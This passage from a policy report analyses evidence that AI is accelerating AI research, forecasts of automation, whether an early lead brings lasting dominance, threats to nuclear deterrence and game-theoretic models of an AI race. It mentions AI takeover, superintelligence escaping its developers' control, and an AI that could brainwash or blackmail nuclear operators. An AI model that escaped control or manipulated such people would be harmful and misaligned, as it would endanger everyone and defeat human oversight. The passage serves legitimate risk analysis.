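Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, questions the assumption that research compute stayed on trend. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips. Tadepalli uses a model in which

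software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

In this model, doubling software progress takes about 3.5 times as much labour if research compute stays the same, but only twice as much if compute doubles too. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. But he infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives, and Anthropic hasn't published the figures that would confirm it. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had planned to check how the company divides its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway.

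This dispute affects forecasts because a company can copy an AI researcher almost at will but has to get more chips from a factory. If extra chips caused much of the speed-up, progress will slow when Anthropic can't get more of them, and a takeoff would have to wait for the slower feedback loops in hardware.

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) treats METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. The evidence for automation is strong because AI was already better at this research than Davidson had realised, and was improving faster. Progress has roughly doubled without hitting a compute bottleneck, which rules out the strictest views about bottlenecks, but a compute shortage could still appear later. Some of the recent gains also came because progress had become easier, for example through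 reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), rather than because more research was done.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But METR also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". Davidson's caution seems right. AI is helping to build better AI, and the effect may already be large, but we can't tell from one year at a faster pace whether the pace will keep rising.

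### What do AI researchers disagree about?

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Eleven worked or had worked at frontier companies, nine were academics, and five came from other companies and nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described much the same route, in which models become very good at coding, then work more independently, and eventually make discoveries of their own.

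The interviewees disagreed about what happens next and when. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at frontier companies. Company researchers may be more confident because they see stronger models earlier, or because people who doubt explosive growth are less likely to join such a company. The interviews can't show which explanation is right. Of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear view on whether companies would release models that can do AI research, half expected companies to keep them in-house and a fifth expected a public release.

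The sample probably favours people who take an intelligence explosion seriously. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, many of whom they found through papers and workshops on self-improving AI. They found ten of the 25 people in the sample through personal contacts and recommendations.

At the July 2025 workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, most participants with strong views expected either rapid progress to superintelligence or slower progress that would level off while AI still fell short of humans in some key areas. Each side could explain away the other's evidence. If models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, for example, a sceptic could call it a sign of limited intelligence, while someone expecting fast progress could blame poor software tools. If AI took over a growing share of research tasks, a sceptic could answer that the well-defined tasks were being automated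 first and that progress would stop when it reached the less well-defined ones.

Some sceptics accept that progress may be very fast but think humans will stay central to it. In this "expanding pie" model, each time AI takes over some of the work, researchers find that further progress requires something new that AI can't yet do.

The participants also disagreed about whether AI that excels at AI research would be good at much else. It might need large amounts of data, or long periods of trial and error, before it could do well in fields such as medicine and manufacturing. If so, governments would have some time between the automation of AI companies and the larger effects on everyone else.

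Both studies predate the sharp rise in automation during 2026, which fits the fast camp's expectations better. But sceptics could reply that METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, which they expected AI to master first.

### What do forecasters predict?

Forecasts are hard to compare because forecasters choose different milestones.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic | Full automation of AI research | By 2028 |
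| METR's simple model | Over 99% of AI research tasks | By 2032 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI researchers that a company would prefer to the best human team | Probably in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35 to 65% before 2028 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI as good as the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
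| Ege Erdil | An explosion that yields AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

Erdil's two forecasts are compatible. A median of 2040 means an even chance of full automation by then, which is consistent with a substantial chance that it happens much earlier. A minister who heard only the median could easily conclude that there was plenty of time.

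Several people have shortened their forecasts. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel attributes the change largely to AI's rapid progress in mathematics. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, whose definition of slow takeoff appeared earlier, now thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months if development continues at its current pace.

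Lifland and colleagues changed their forecast mainly because of METR's assessment, from which they infer that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4 percent. They then tried several ways of predicting when AI would surpass the best human researchers. Extending Anthropic's automation figures gave late 2027, and extending staff-reported productivity gains gave mid-2028. Their full model, adjusted to match METR's estimate, gave February 2027. These dates are fairly close together, but most of the methods use recent data from the same company, so an error in that data could skew several results at once.

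### How good were past forecasts?

Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters, people with the best records in predicting geopolitical events, underestimated it the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as developments they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

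Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI progress. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. It scored 94 percent by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an unsolved problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of those in September 2026. However, most forecasters correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

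The AI Futures Project has one of the better forecasting records. Its 2025 scenario *AI 2027* depicted AI fully automating coding and then reaching superintelligence, both in 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had moved at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace by early 2026, which they later revised to about 75 percent. The scenario was still far closer than most forecasts of the time.

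This record gives governments a reason to give less weight to superforecasters' long timelines and to take company leaders more seriously than their commercial interests would suggest. Governments should still allow for delays in the leaders' timelines. Toner and colleagues noted in January 2026 that OpenAI aimed to build a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. If that takes one to three times as long as planned, counting from January 2026, it will arrive between March 2028 and mid-2032.

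The forecasting record is weaker evidence about what happens after automation. Todd scored forecasts of benchmarks, revenue and the use of AI at work, where forecasters could do well by extending a trend, but nobody has a record of predicting intelligence explosions. A period of unexpectedly fast progress also makes all optimistic forecasters look good, whether or not their reasons were good.

### What would change the estimate?

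The strongest new evidence for a rapid takeoff would be a speed-up that independent testers could see in released models from several companies. If Anthropic's next models returned to the old trend, the past year would look more like a single jump, and the estimated likelihood of a rapid takeoff should come down.

Figures on research compute would help show how much of the acceleration AI has caused. If progress kept speeding up while research compute grew at its usual rate, a software explosion would look more likely. If progress rose and fell with the supply of chips, or if researchers became much more productive but models improved no faster, the bottlenecks would look serious.

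Other evidence would have to come from inside the companies. Toner and colleagues suggest comparing how much compute companies give to experiments designed mainly by AI and to those designed mainly by people, to show how far managers trust AI's judgement. A rapid takeoff would also look more likely if AI began to run whole research projects, from the first idea to the conclusions, and did well on messy tasks. It would look less likely if researchers kept finding essential new work that AI couldn't do. Hiring and layoffs are a poor guide, because in a fast takeoff AI could sideline human researchers before staff numbers changed.

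The gap between a company's best internal model and its best public one is also worth tracking. If the gap widens, the company may be keeping its strongest models for its own research, and public benchmarks will become less useful when governments most need them.

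## Would the first state to get there gain lasting dominance?

The value of racing to superintelligence depends on what the first state would gain that a close second would not. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models the race as a game in which the size of the winner's advantage helps determine whether racing is worthwhile. A government might accept great risks to avoid coming second if the winner could dominate all other states permanently, but the same risks would bring only a temporary lead if a rival could catch up within a year or two.

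The larger potential gain is a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom defines as enough for "complete world domination". *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adds the condition that the holder keeps its position indefinitely, which is hard to meet. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, but it didn't use that lead to impose its will on the Soviet Union, and it couldn't stop the Soviets from building a bomb.

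### From a lead of months to a gap of years

In a January 2025 essay quoted in 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important*, Dario Amodei argued cautiously that because AI can help make smarter AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". He had a short lead in mind. Gadget Review's *Anthropic CEO* reports his estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek had come close to American models that were seven to ten months older.

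A takeoff could turn such a lead into a much larger gap. Suppose that one state is six months ahead of another at today's pace of progress. If AI research in the leading state speeds up tenfold in January, by July it will have made five years' worth of progress at the old pace, while its rival will have only just reached the point where its own research speeds up. Five years is longer than the time between GPT-2, which struggled to write a coherent page, and GPT-4.

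The gap might not last, though. If each state's speed-up ends after a year and the rival follows the same path, the gap closes.

| Months since the leader's takeoff began | Leader's progress | Rival's progress | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 12 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 18 | 10.5 | 10 | 0.5 |

(Progress is in years at today's pace, counted from the leader's starting point.)

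The leader keeps its full five-year advantage for only six months. To dominate for longer, it has to use that time to stop the rival from catching up or to build something the rival can't match later. The gap would also last if AI development kept accelerating, because a six-month lead would then represent more and more progress.

The same arithmetic applies to economic growth. A country six months ahead on the same growth path is about 1.5 percent richer if output grows by 3 percent a year, 41 percent richer if output doubles every year, and 64 times as rich if it doubles every month. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?* (2025), Tom Davidson of Forethought concludes that if growth kept getting faster, the leading country could eventually produce more than 99 percent of world output without attacking anyone, but only if it tried hard to. Davidson sets aside the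 possibility that other countries would use force to prevent this.

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that economies could grow by tens of percent a year once robots do physical work. He thinks robot factories could then supply the leading state with millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones.

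### When would a lead keep growing?

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND study, models when a lead in AGI would grow and when it would shrink. The model tracks the gaps between two blocs, a leader and a follower, in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and their hardware and other capital. It assumes that AI can do any job a person can, works reliably and stays under human control. In the model, the leader gets a head start of three months to two years. The head start then fades, and feedback within the two economies determines whether the gaps widen.

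Two forces narrow the gaps. The follower imitates the leader's technology, and the leader eventually runs out of new places to use AI. Two others widen them, because using AI produces experience that improves it, and better AI finds more uses. If hardware is plentiful and there is no intelligence explosion, the lead grows when

learning from use × uptake of better AI > imitation × saturation

For example, if imitation and saturation would each close about a fifth of their gap every year, the right-hand side is 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. The lead then grows if learning and uptake are both even slightly above 0.2.

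Scarce hardware slows the leader but doesn't guarantee that the follower catches up. A leader that spends its extra income on chips and data centres can use more AI, learn more from using it and earn still more. An intelligence explosion can widen the lead even without this feedback, because better AI then increases the gap in quality by itself.

Nobody knows how strong these forces would be, so Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The table shows the results after 20 years for the case where investment responds quickly to higher productivity.

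| Length of head start | Two blocs converge | Lead grows, but to less than 100 times the follower's income | Leader reaches 100 times the follower's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 6 months | 20% | 27% | 53% |
| 12 months | 21% | 23% | 57% |
| 24 months | 22% | 16% | 62% |

These figures are shares of simulations, not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The input for how AI quality affects its own growth is equally likely to fall anywhere between −0.3 and 0.5, and any value above zero counts as an intelligence explosion. About five eighths of the simulations therefore assume an intelligence explosion from the start, and these produced 96 percent of the hundredfold gaps. The leader was far from dominant in the simulations where its lead grew but stayed below a hundredfold. It was on average only about 30 percent richer after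 20 years.

Comparisons between simulations are more informative than the totals. A longer head start barely affected whether the lead grew, but it made an extreme gap more likely. Even with an intelligence explosion, the leader took about ten years on average to become a hundred times as rich.

Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. Without an intelligence explosion, tight restrictions on the leader's chips, supply chains and infrastructure prevented a hundredfold gap in 30 to 93 percent of cases, depending on how severe they were. The success rate fell to between 3 and 12 percent with an intelligence explosion, but rose to about a quarter if the follower imposed severe restrictions early.

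A hundredfold gap in income wouldn't necessarily let the leading state impose its will. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output, yet they have not been able to make it give up its nuclear weapons.

### Could AI defeat nuclear deterrence?

North Korea can resist much richer states because it could retaliate with nuclear weapons. A state has a second-strike capability if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. In a November 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, discussed how AI might threaten this capability. An attacker could try to destroy every weapon at once, block launch orders, or shoot down the missiles that survive.

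Submarines are the hardest weapons to find, and a single one may carry as many as 200 warheads. They are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another, and radar hardly penetrates seawater. AI could help find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that scan for wakes. The defender could respond with jamming or with decoys that play recordings of a submarine. During the Cold War, the United States became good at tracking Soviet submarines, which had to pass through narrow straits, but never good enough to destroy them all.

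Missile launchers that travel by road are probably more vulnerable, because AI is well suited to searching large collections of satellite images and could greatly shrink the area an attacker would need to bombard. But Winter-Levy and Lalwani point out that defenders can hide launchers under netting or in tunnels, build decoys and drive faster, none of which requires advanced AI.

Missile defence has to track perhaps hundreds of missiles travelling at 20 times the speed of sound and destroy them within half an hour. Winter-Levy says the United States might spend $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that could perhaps stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Even a perfect missile shield would leave other ways to deliver a bomb. James Fearon, a political scientist, suggests in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues,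 2025) that a threatened state could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's country or use underwater drones near its ports. Russia is already developing a long-range nuclear torpedo.

Winter-Levy considers a cyberattack on nuclear command the most plausible route and the hardest to assess. It could disable early warning systems or delay orders while other forces attacked. But the attacker couldn't test its malware on the real network without appearing to start a war, and the effects would probably be temporary. British submarines also carry sealed instructions from the prime minister in case the government is destroyed. Fearon recommends disconnecting nuclear systems more thoroughly from outside networks. He admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who run them.

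Fearon argues more broadly that no state could be confident a disarming strike would work. Thousands of steps would have to work the first time, and no state could rehearse the strike against the real target. Better AI could improve the simulations, but nobody could know whether they were right, so a president would have to launch hundreds of nuclear weapons based on an untested prediction.

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the opposing case, mainly on the basis of cost. A missile might cost $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, so the side that builds missiles has the advantage. If AI did most of the design, testing and paperwork, the leading state might build interceptors for $100,000 each while its rival's missiles still cost $1 million. It could also afford large fleets of radar satellites and underwater drones to track submarines.

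The numbers don't quite support this. The interceptor in the example becomes a hundred times cheaper, but Pimpale forecasts only a tenfold fall in military costs by the mid-2030s. After a tenfold fall, an interceptor would cost as much as a missile, and cheap decoys would still favour the side with the missiles. Even a tenfold fall is ambitious. At two American launch companies whose accounts Pimpale examines, research and administration make up about half to two thirds of spending. Eliminating both would make their products only two to three times cheaper, so a tenfold fall would also require much cheaper production. Pimpale's partial answer is that many components cost far more to design and test than to make.

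Fearon's case also has a weakness, because an attacker might not need complete success. Many academics think victory would be meaningless if even a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons got through, but American policy has long treated losing two cities as very different from losing twenty. If AI seemed able to limit losses to the smaller number, American threats might become more credible in a crisis, even if no president wanted to carry them out.

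Countermeasures also take time, and in a rapid takeoff the defender might not have enough. Winter-Levy expects dangerous "windows of vulnerability" if AI improves faster than rivals can adapt. Other states would see new satellites, interceptors or underwater sensors, but they might not notice if a rival suddenly became much better at analysing intelligence it already had. In a takeoff confined to software, intelligence analysis and cyberattack would threaten deterrence first, because most of the equipment Pimpale describes would take longer to build.

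On the present evidence, a lead of months is unlikely to make a disarming strike on Russia, China or the United States look safe. States that have neither nuclear weapons nor an ally prepared to use them on their behalf lack this protection. Fearon notes that early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. A large lead in military AI could have a similar effect against many other countries, even if the nuclear balance did not change.

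### What erodes a lead?

A rival could avoid repeating the leader's research and training by stealing the trained model, which is a set of files that a spy could copy. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. The rival would still need chips to run the stolen model, and with a tenth of the leader's chips it could run only about a tenth as many copies.

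A reader commenting on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* objects that spying and the spread of ideas happen at human speed, so if one country made progress at 100 times the normal pace, leaks to its rivals wouldn't speed up to match. This is a good argument about stolen designs, which could be out of date within weeks, but it is weaker for a stolen model that can do AI research, because the thief gets a research workforce and could start a takeoff of its own.

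Rivals can also learn from models that companies release. They can ask a model a large number of questions and train their own on the answers, which is often cheaper than discovering the same methods independently. If a company publishes an open model, anyone with enough hardware can download and run it. But neither method works on a model that its developer keeps in-house, as companies might do during a takeoff, so a lead could last longer if outsiders know little about it.

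To set the upper limit on how fast the gap in AI quality could widen, Sytsma assumed that imitation and other forms of diffusion would erase three quarters of the leader's software speed-up. The remaining quarter still produced an explosive lead in the model. However, there is no historical case to check the three-quarters assumption against.

The time needed to build things limits what the leader can do with its advantage. Sytsma cites construction times of two and a half to six and a half years for chip factories and 15 months to five and a half years for data centres. In the six-month example above, the rival was nearly level again after 18 months, before the leader could have finished even the fastest chip factory. Fearon points out that even a brilliant weapon design has to go through engineering, production and training before soldiers can use it. AI could shorten these stages, but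 they also involve people and organisations with conflicting interests. The delays could hurt the follower too, since a state short of chips when the takeoff began couldn't quickly build more.

### What if leaders only believe in dominance?

Leaders have to act before they know whether dominance is possible, and they may misjudge whether it is. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that fear of a disarming strike could lead to preventive action even if such a strike were technically impossible. According to *Demonstrating Restraint*, a state that expected to lose its sovereignty might accept the risk of nuclear war to keep it.

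Less drastic reactions could also be dangerous. Pimpale expects worried states to build more weapons, leave themselves less time to make decisions and rely more on launching as soon as they detect an attack. Winter-Levy warns that they might give lower-ranking officers authority to launch, in case an attack cuts leaders off from their forces. Each step makes retaliation more certain but also raises the risk of accidental war.

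Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that people often overestimate how well a new technology works. A government might therefore trust its own AI too much. He expects states confident in their second-strike capability to take fewer dangerous risks with AI in their nuclear forces, and states that doubt it to take more. Fearon's argument can therefore make the world safer only if the states that feel threatened accept it. An American president who accepted it would still have to worry about whether nuclear planners in Beijing and Moscow did.

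## Why might rival states race even if both would be safer not to?

Two governments that want only safety can still push each other into a race. Suppose the United States builds a huge data centre to protect its networks from AI-driven cyberattacks. Officials in Beijing can see the building on satellite images, but they can't tell what the models inside it are for. If they assume the worst and speed up China's own programme, American officials will think their fears were justified and build another data centre. This is the security dilemma. The political scientist Robert Jervis, who wrote the standard account of it in 1978, argued that uncertainty drives it, above all when states can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

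### Hard to count and easy to hide

In a chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that AI makes the dilemma worse because outsiders can count so little of a rival's progress. That progress consists largely of data, code and work on private computing clusters, and a developer can copy code, hide it or reveal only part of it. A government can estimate how much compute a rival has, but finding out what the rival is doing with it is much harder. A foreign government might also mistake a private company's rush to release a product for state policy.

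Even with better access, governments might not be able to tell which of them is ahead, because tests of AI are imprecise and often wrong. Rendall and colleagues warn that two governments could therefore disagree about this and both enter a war expecting to win.

The same models also serve both civilian and military uses. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who contributed another chapter to the volume, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because inspectors would need access to a state's economic secrets as well as its military ones. *The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, cites earlier work in which Vaynman and Andrew Coe argue that arms control is so rare because inspections that reveal enough to prove a state is complying may also reveal enough to endanger it.

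### Trading safety for speed

A state that fears falling behind can save time by taking fewer precautions. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model this as a contest between teams to build the first powerful AI. The model gives each team a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety), and the highest score wins:

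score = capability − safety

The winner's AI works as intended with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 therefore has a 30 percent chance of causing one.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

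Suppose two teams have µ and e both equal to 1, and neither knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. But it also slightly raises the risk of disaster in the half of cases it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when both teams set safety at 0.5, so disaster follows half the time.

Now suppose each team knows the other's capability. The leader sets its safety level at its lead divided by e, the enmity between the teams. If it were any more careful, the second team would gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking it. With a lead of 0.2 and e at 1, the leader sets safety at 0.2. The average lead between two such teams is one third, so average safety is also one third and the average chance of disaster is two thirds.

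The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Race | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

A race is safer when the teams are less hostile to each other, because a team that can accept a rival's success has less reason to gamble. It is also safer when winning depends more on skill and less on cutting precautions. Adding competitors usually raises the risk.

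Surprisingly, knowing how close rivals are makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows its rivals are close also knows that a small cut in safety could win it the race. So even an accurate intelligence report that a rival has nearly caught up could do harm.

Armstrong and colleagues' model isn't a good argument against inspections, because the teams in it can't agree to slow down, and they learn about capability rather than compliance. Inspectors would find out whether a rival is keeping an agreement, which could give a state a reason to keep it too. Armstrong and colleagues themselves note that secrecy can make trust, and so agreement, harder to reach.

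### When is racing the best reply?

Unlike these teams, states can also choose to hold back. In the table below, higher numbers are better, and each box gives A's payoff first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If state B holds back, state A gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to hold back doesn't solve it because each side gains by breaking the promise.

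Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use these payoffs at one stage of their argument in *Against racing to AGI*. They warn that only the order of the numbers means much, so any threshold calculated from them is just an illustration.

The payoff of 4 for racing alone assumes that the winner stays in control of what it builds. If a lone racer instead has a probability p of losing control of its AI and ending up with 0, racing alone is worth 4 × (1 − p). Once p is above 25 percent, this is less than the 3 each state gets when both hold back. A state then does best to hold back if its rival does, but it should still race if its rival races, because 1 is better than 0. Both holding back and both racing are now stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on whether the states trust each other to hold back.

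How much trust a state needs also depends on p. If its rival will hold back with probability q, the state does better by holding back too when q is above 1/(4p).

| Chance that a lone racer loses control (p) | Value of racing alone | How likely the rival must be to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.6 | Racing is better even if the rival is certain to hold back |
| 30% | 2.8 | 83% |
| 40% | 2.4 | 63% |
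| 50% | 2.0 | 50% |
| 75% | 1.0 | 33% |

In these figures, the payoff stays at 1 when both states race. If loss of control lowers that payoff too, states need less trust in each other to hold back. If it lowers the payoff below that of surrender, a state should hold back even when its rival races. The physicist Arthur Compton reasoned this way when some people feared that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. He thought accepting Nazi slavery was better than risking the end of humanity.

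Governments may not think like Compton. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. In the table, a leader who put the risk at 20 percent would race. A larger prize would lead leaders to accept more risk. If they valued winning alone at 6 instead of 4, they would race unless they put the risk above 50 percent.

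### Do the prize and the danger rise together?

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study, reach the same two situations by another route. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that neglects safety. The first to build AGI gets A and the other gets B. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost c, which stands for catastrophes such as war or loss of control. A cautious country facing one that accelerates has a probability x of getting there first. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

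(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating alone, which is its extra chance of being first multiplied by how much more being first is worth than being second. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.3, the gain is 0.2 × 8, or 1.6. Both countries race if c is 1, but if c is 2, both can safely hold back as long as each expects the other to.

The study also considers a race that lasts many rounds, with some chance that AGI arrives in each. This gives countries time to notice cheating and punish it by racing themselves. If AGI seems close, they have little time left to punish cheating, and the benefits of restraint before AGI arrives count for less. In a simple version of the example, each country picks one pace and keeps to it, and c is 1. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each year, restraint has to bring about 0.07 more in yearly benefits than racing does.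 At 50 percent, it has to bring 0.6 more, nine times as much. A government that expected a rapid takeoff might therefore be much more tempted to race, unless it also thought that c was larger than the gain from being first.

Abraham and colleagues treat the prize and the danger as separate, which they list as a limitation of the model. Katzke and Futerman argue that the two are connected, without estimating the risk of losing control. To justify a race, they argue, superintelligence would have to be able to overpower the armed forces of other great powers, so it would threaten its own developers just as much if it escaped their control. It would also have to improve too quickly for rivals to catch up, which would leave little time to work out how to control it. If they are right, any reason to raise the 4 in the payoff table is also a reason to raise p.

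A race would bring other dangers even if the AI stayed under human control. A rival that expected to lose might steal the technology or go to war. The few people in charge of a superintelligence would also have a decisive advantage over everyone else in their own country. That would make a coup far easier, and a coup could end the liberal democracy that the race was meant to protect.

This is a strong argument about how bad a loss of control would be, and a reasonable one that speed makes it more likely, but it doesn't show whether p is 5 percent or 50 percent. Katzke and Futerman assign each state a payoff of 10 if both hold back, and a payoff of 2 to a state that races alone. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will hold back too. They conclude that verification could be far from perfect, but that conclusion depends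 largely on the payoffs they chose.

They also give an example in which a state would still race. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control. A government concerned only with its own survival would build it. It would change its mind if an agreement could reduce the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10 percent.

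Such an agreement may be harder to check than Katzke and Futerman suggest. They expect a superintelligence project to need enormous data centres and to look different from civilian AI. The data centres are visible, but it may be hard to tell what they are being used for, because the same chips, and often the same models, also serve customers. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make checking harder.

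Both papers accept that states can hold back if the danger is large enough and each can check what the other is doing. They disagree about whether a large prize must come with a large danger. Leaders might also believe in the prize but dismiss the danger, and then they would race however large it really was.

### Would a lead buy time for safety?

Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that the danger is a reason to compete, because "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". In his view, a country a year ahead, unlike one with a rival close behind, could spend six months on safety and still finish first. The leader could then use its strong position to set up an international safety regime. The model by Armstrong and colleagues supports part of this argument, since a leader with known rivals takes more precautions when its lead is larger.

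Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider but reject another argument for speed, that slowing AI progress would also slow progress on safety. On this argument, safety researchers need powerful AI systems to study and may also need them as research assistants.

Opponents of racing argue that it leaves less time at every stage to make AI safe. If racing doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of AI before a more dangerous one arrives. Tests for dangerous behaviour are also of little use if a developer won't stop when a test finds some, for fear of falling behind. And a technical method that made AI do what its developers intended wouldn't prevent them from misusing it, or stop a frightened rival from starting a war. Preventing misuse and war requires laws and agreements, which take time to make.

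Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States would use a lead in AI as Aschenbrenner hopes. His plan requires the country to reach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack, and then to intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable harm. It also requires an American government that cares enough about safety to slow down, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration.

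Aschenbrenner is right that a large lead is safer than a small one, but racing may not produce one. If both countries double their pace, a rival that was a year behind needs only six months to reach the leader's present position, so the leader loses half of the time it meant to spend on safety.

### Could a faster race be more stable?

Kreps defends speed for a different reason. She thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when no state knows what its rivals can do. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union stumbled through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster development would shorten the dangerous period if governments could follow it through published test results and compute figures. AGI might then help rivals avoid misunderstandings, for example by forecasting how each would react to a blockade.

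Her argument depends on openness, and she admits that a state might hide its progress while its rival reveals its own. A race makes that more likely. In the same volume, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that competition already leads companies to cut corners. Some once held models back for many months before release, but by 2025 they typically gave outside testers a few days to a few weeks to test them. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also let each company relax its safeguards if others did.

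Kreps's timeline is also out of date. In 2025, she expected full AGI to take another 15 to 30 years, which would mean a very long period of uncertainty. If AGI is only a few years away, as many forecasters now think, that period will be short even if states make no extra effort to speed up development. Her case for openness is stronger than her case for speed, and states could publish test results without racing.

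### What if the rival races anyway?

Rendall and colleagues warn that a state that races could lose, provoke a war, or lose control of the AI it builds. On war, they worry that shorter decision times would tempt states, especially those falling behind, to automate nuclear launch decisions. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system was a step in this direction. Only loss of control is a new danger, and it threatens every country no matter who wins.

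Pressure to race could come from outside the two leading states. If many developers can build a dangerous system, the least cautious one determines the outcome. A 2020 survey found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of these projects could compete with the leading developers today, but an agreement between two governments wouldn't automatically cover projects in other countries.

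Because no state gains when a rival loses control, Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing safety research even without a wider agreement. During the Cold War, the United States similarly told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. However, sharing could make racing more attractive. If shared research cut p from 40 to 20 percent, the value of racing alone in the payoff table would rise from 2.4 to 3.2, and racing would again be the better choice. But a race would also be less likely to end in disaster, so sharing could still be worthwhile.

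Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a government should do if its rival is certain to race. They consider that case unrealistic because a rival's choice depends partly on what it expects others to do. With p at 40 percent, a state holds back if it is at least 63 percent sure that its rival will too. Suppose it is 70 percent sure, and then the rival's president promises to win the AI race no matter what. If the state's confidence falls to 60 percent, it will start racing, even if the promise was meant only for voters at home.

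## Are the United States and China already in an AI arms race?

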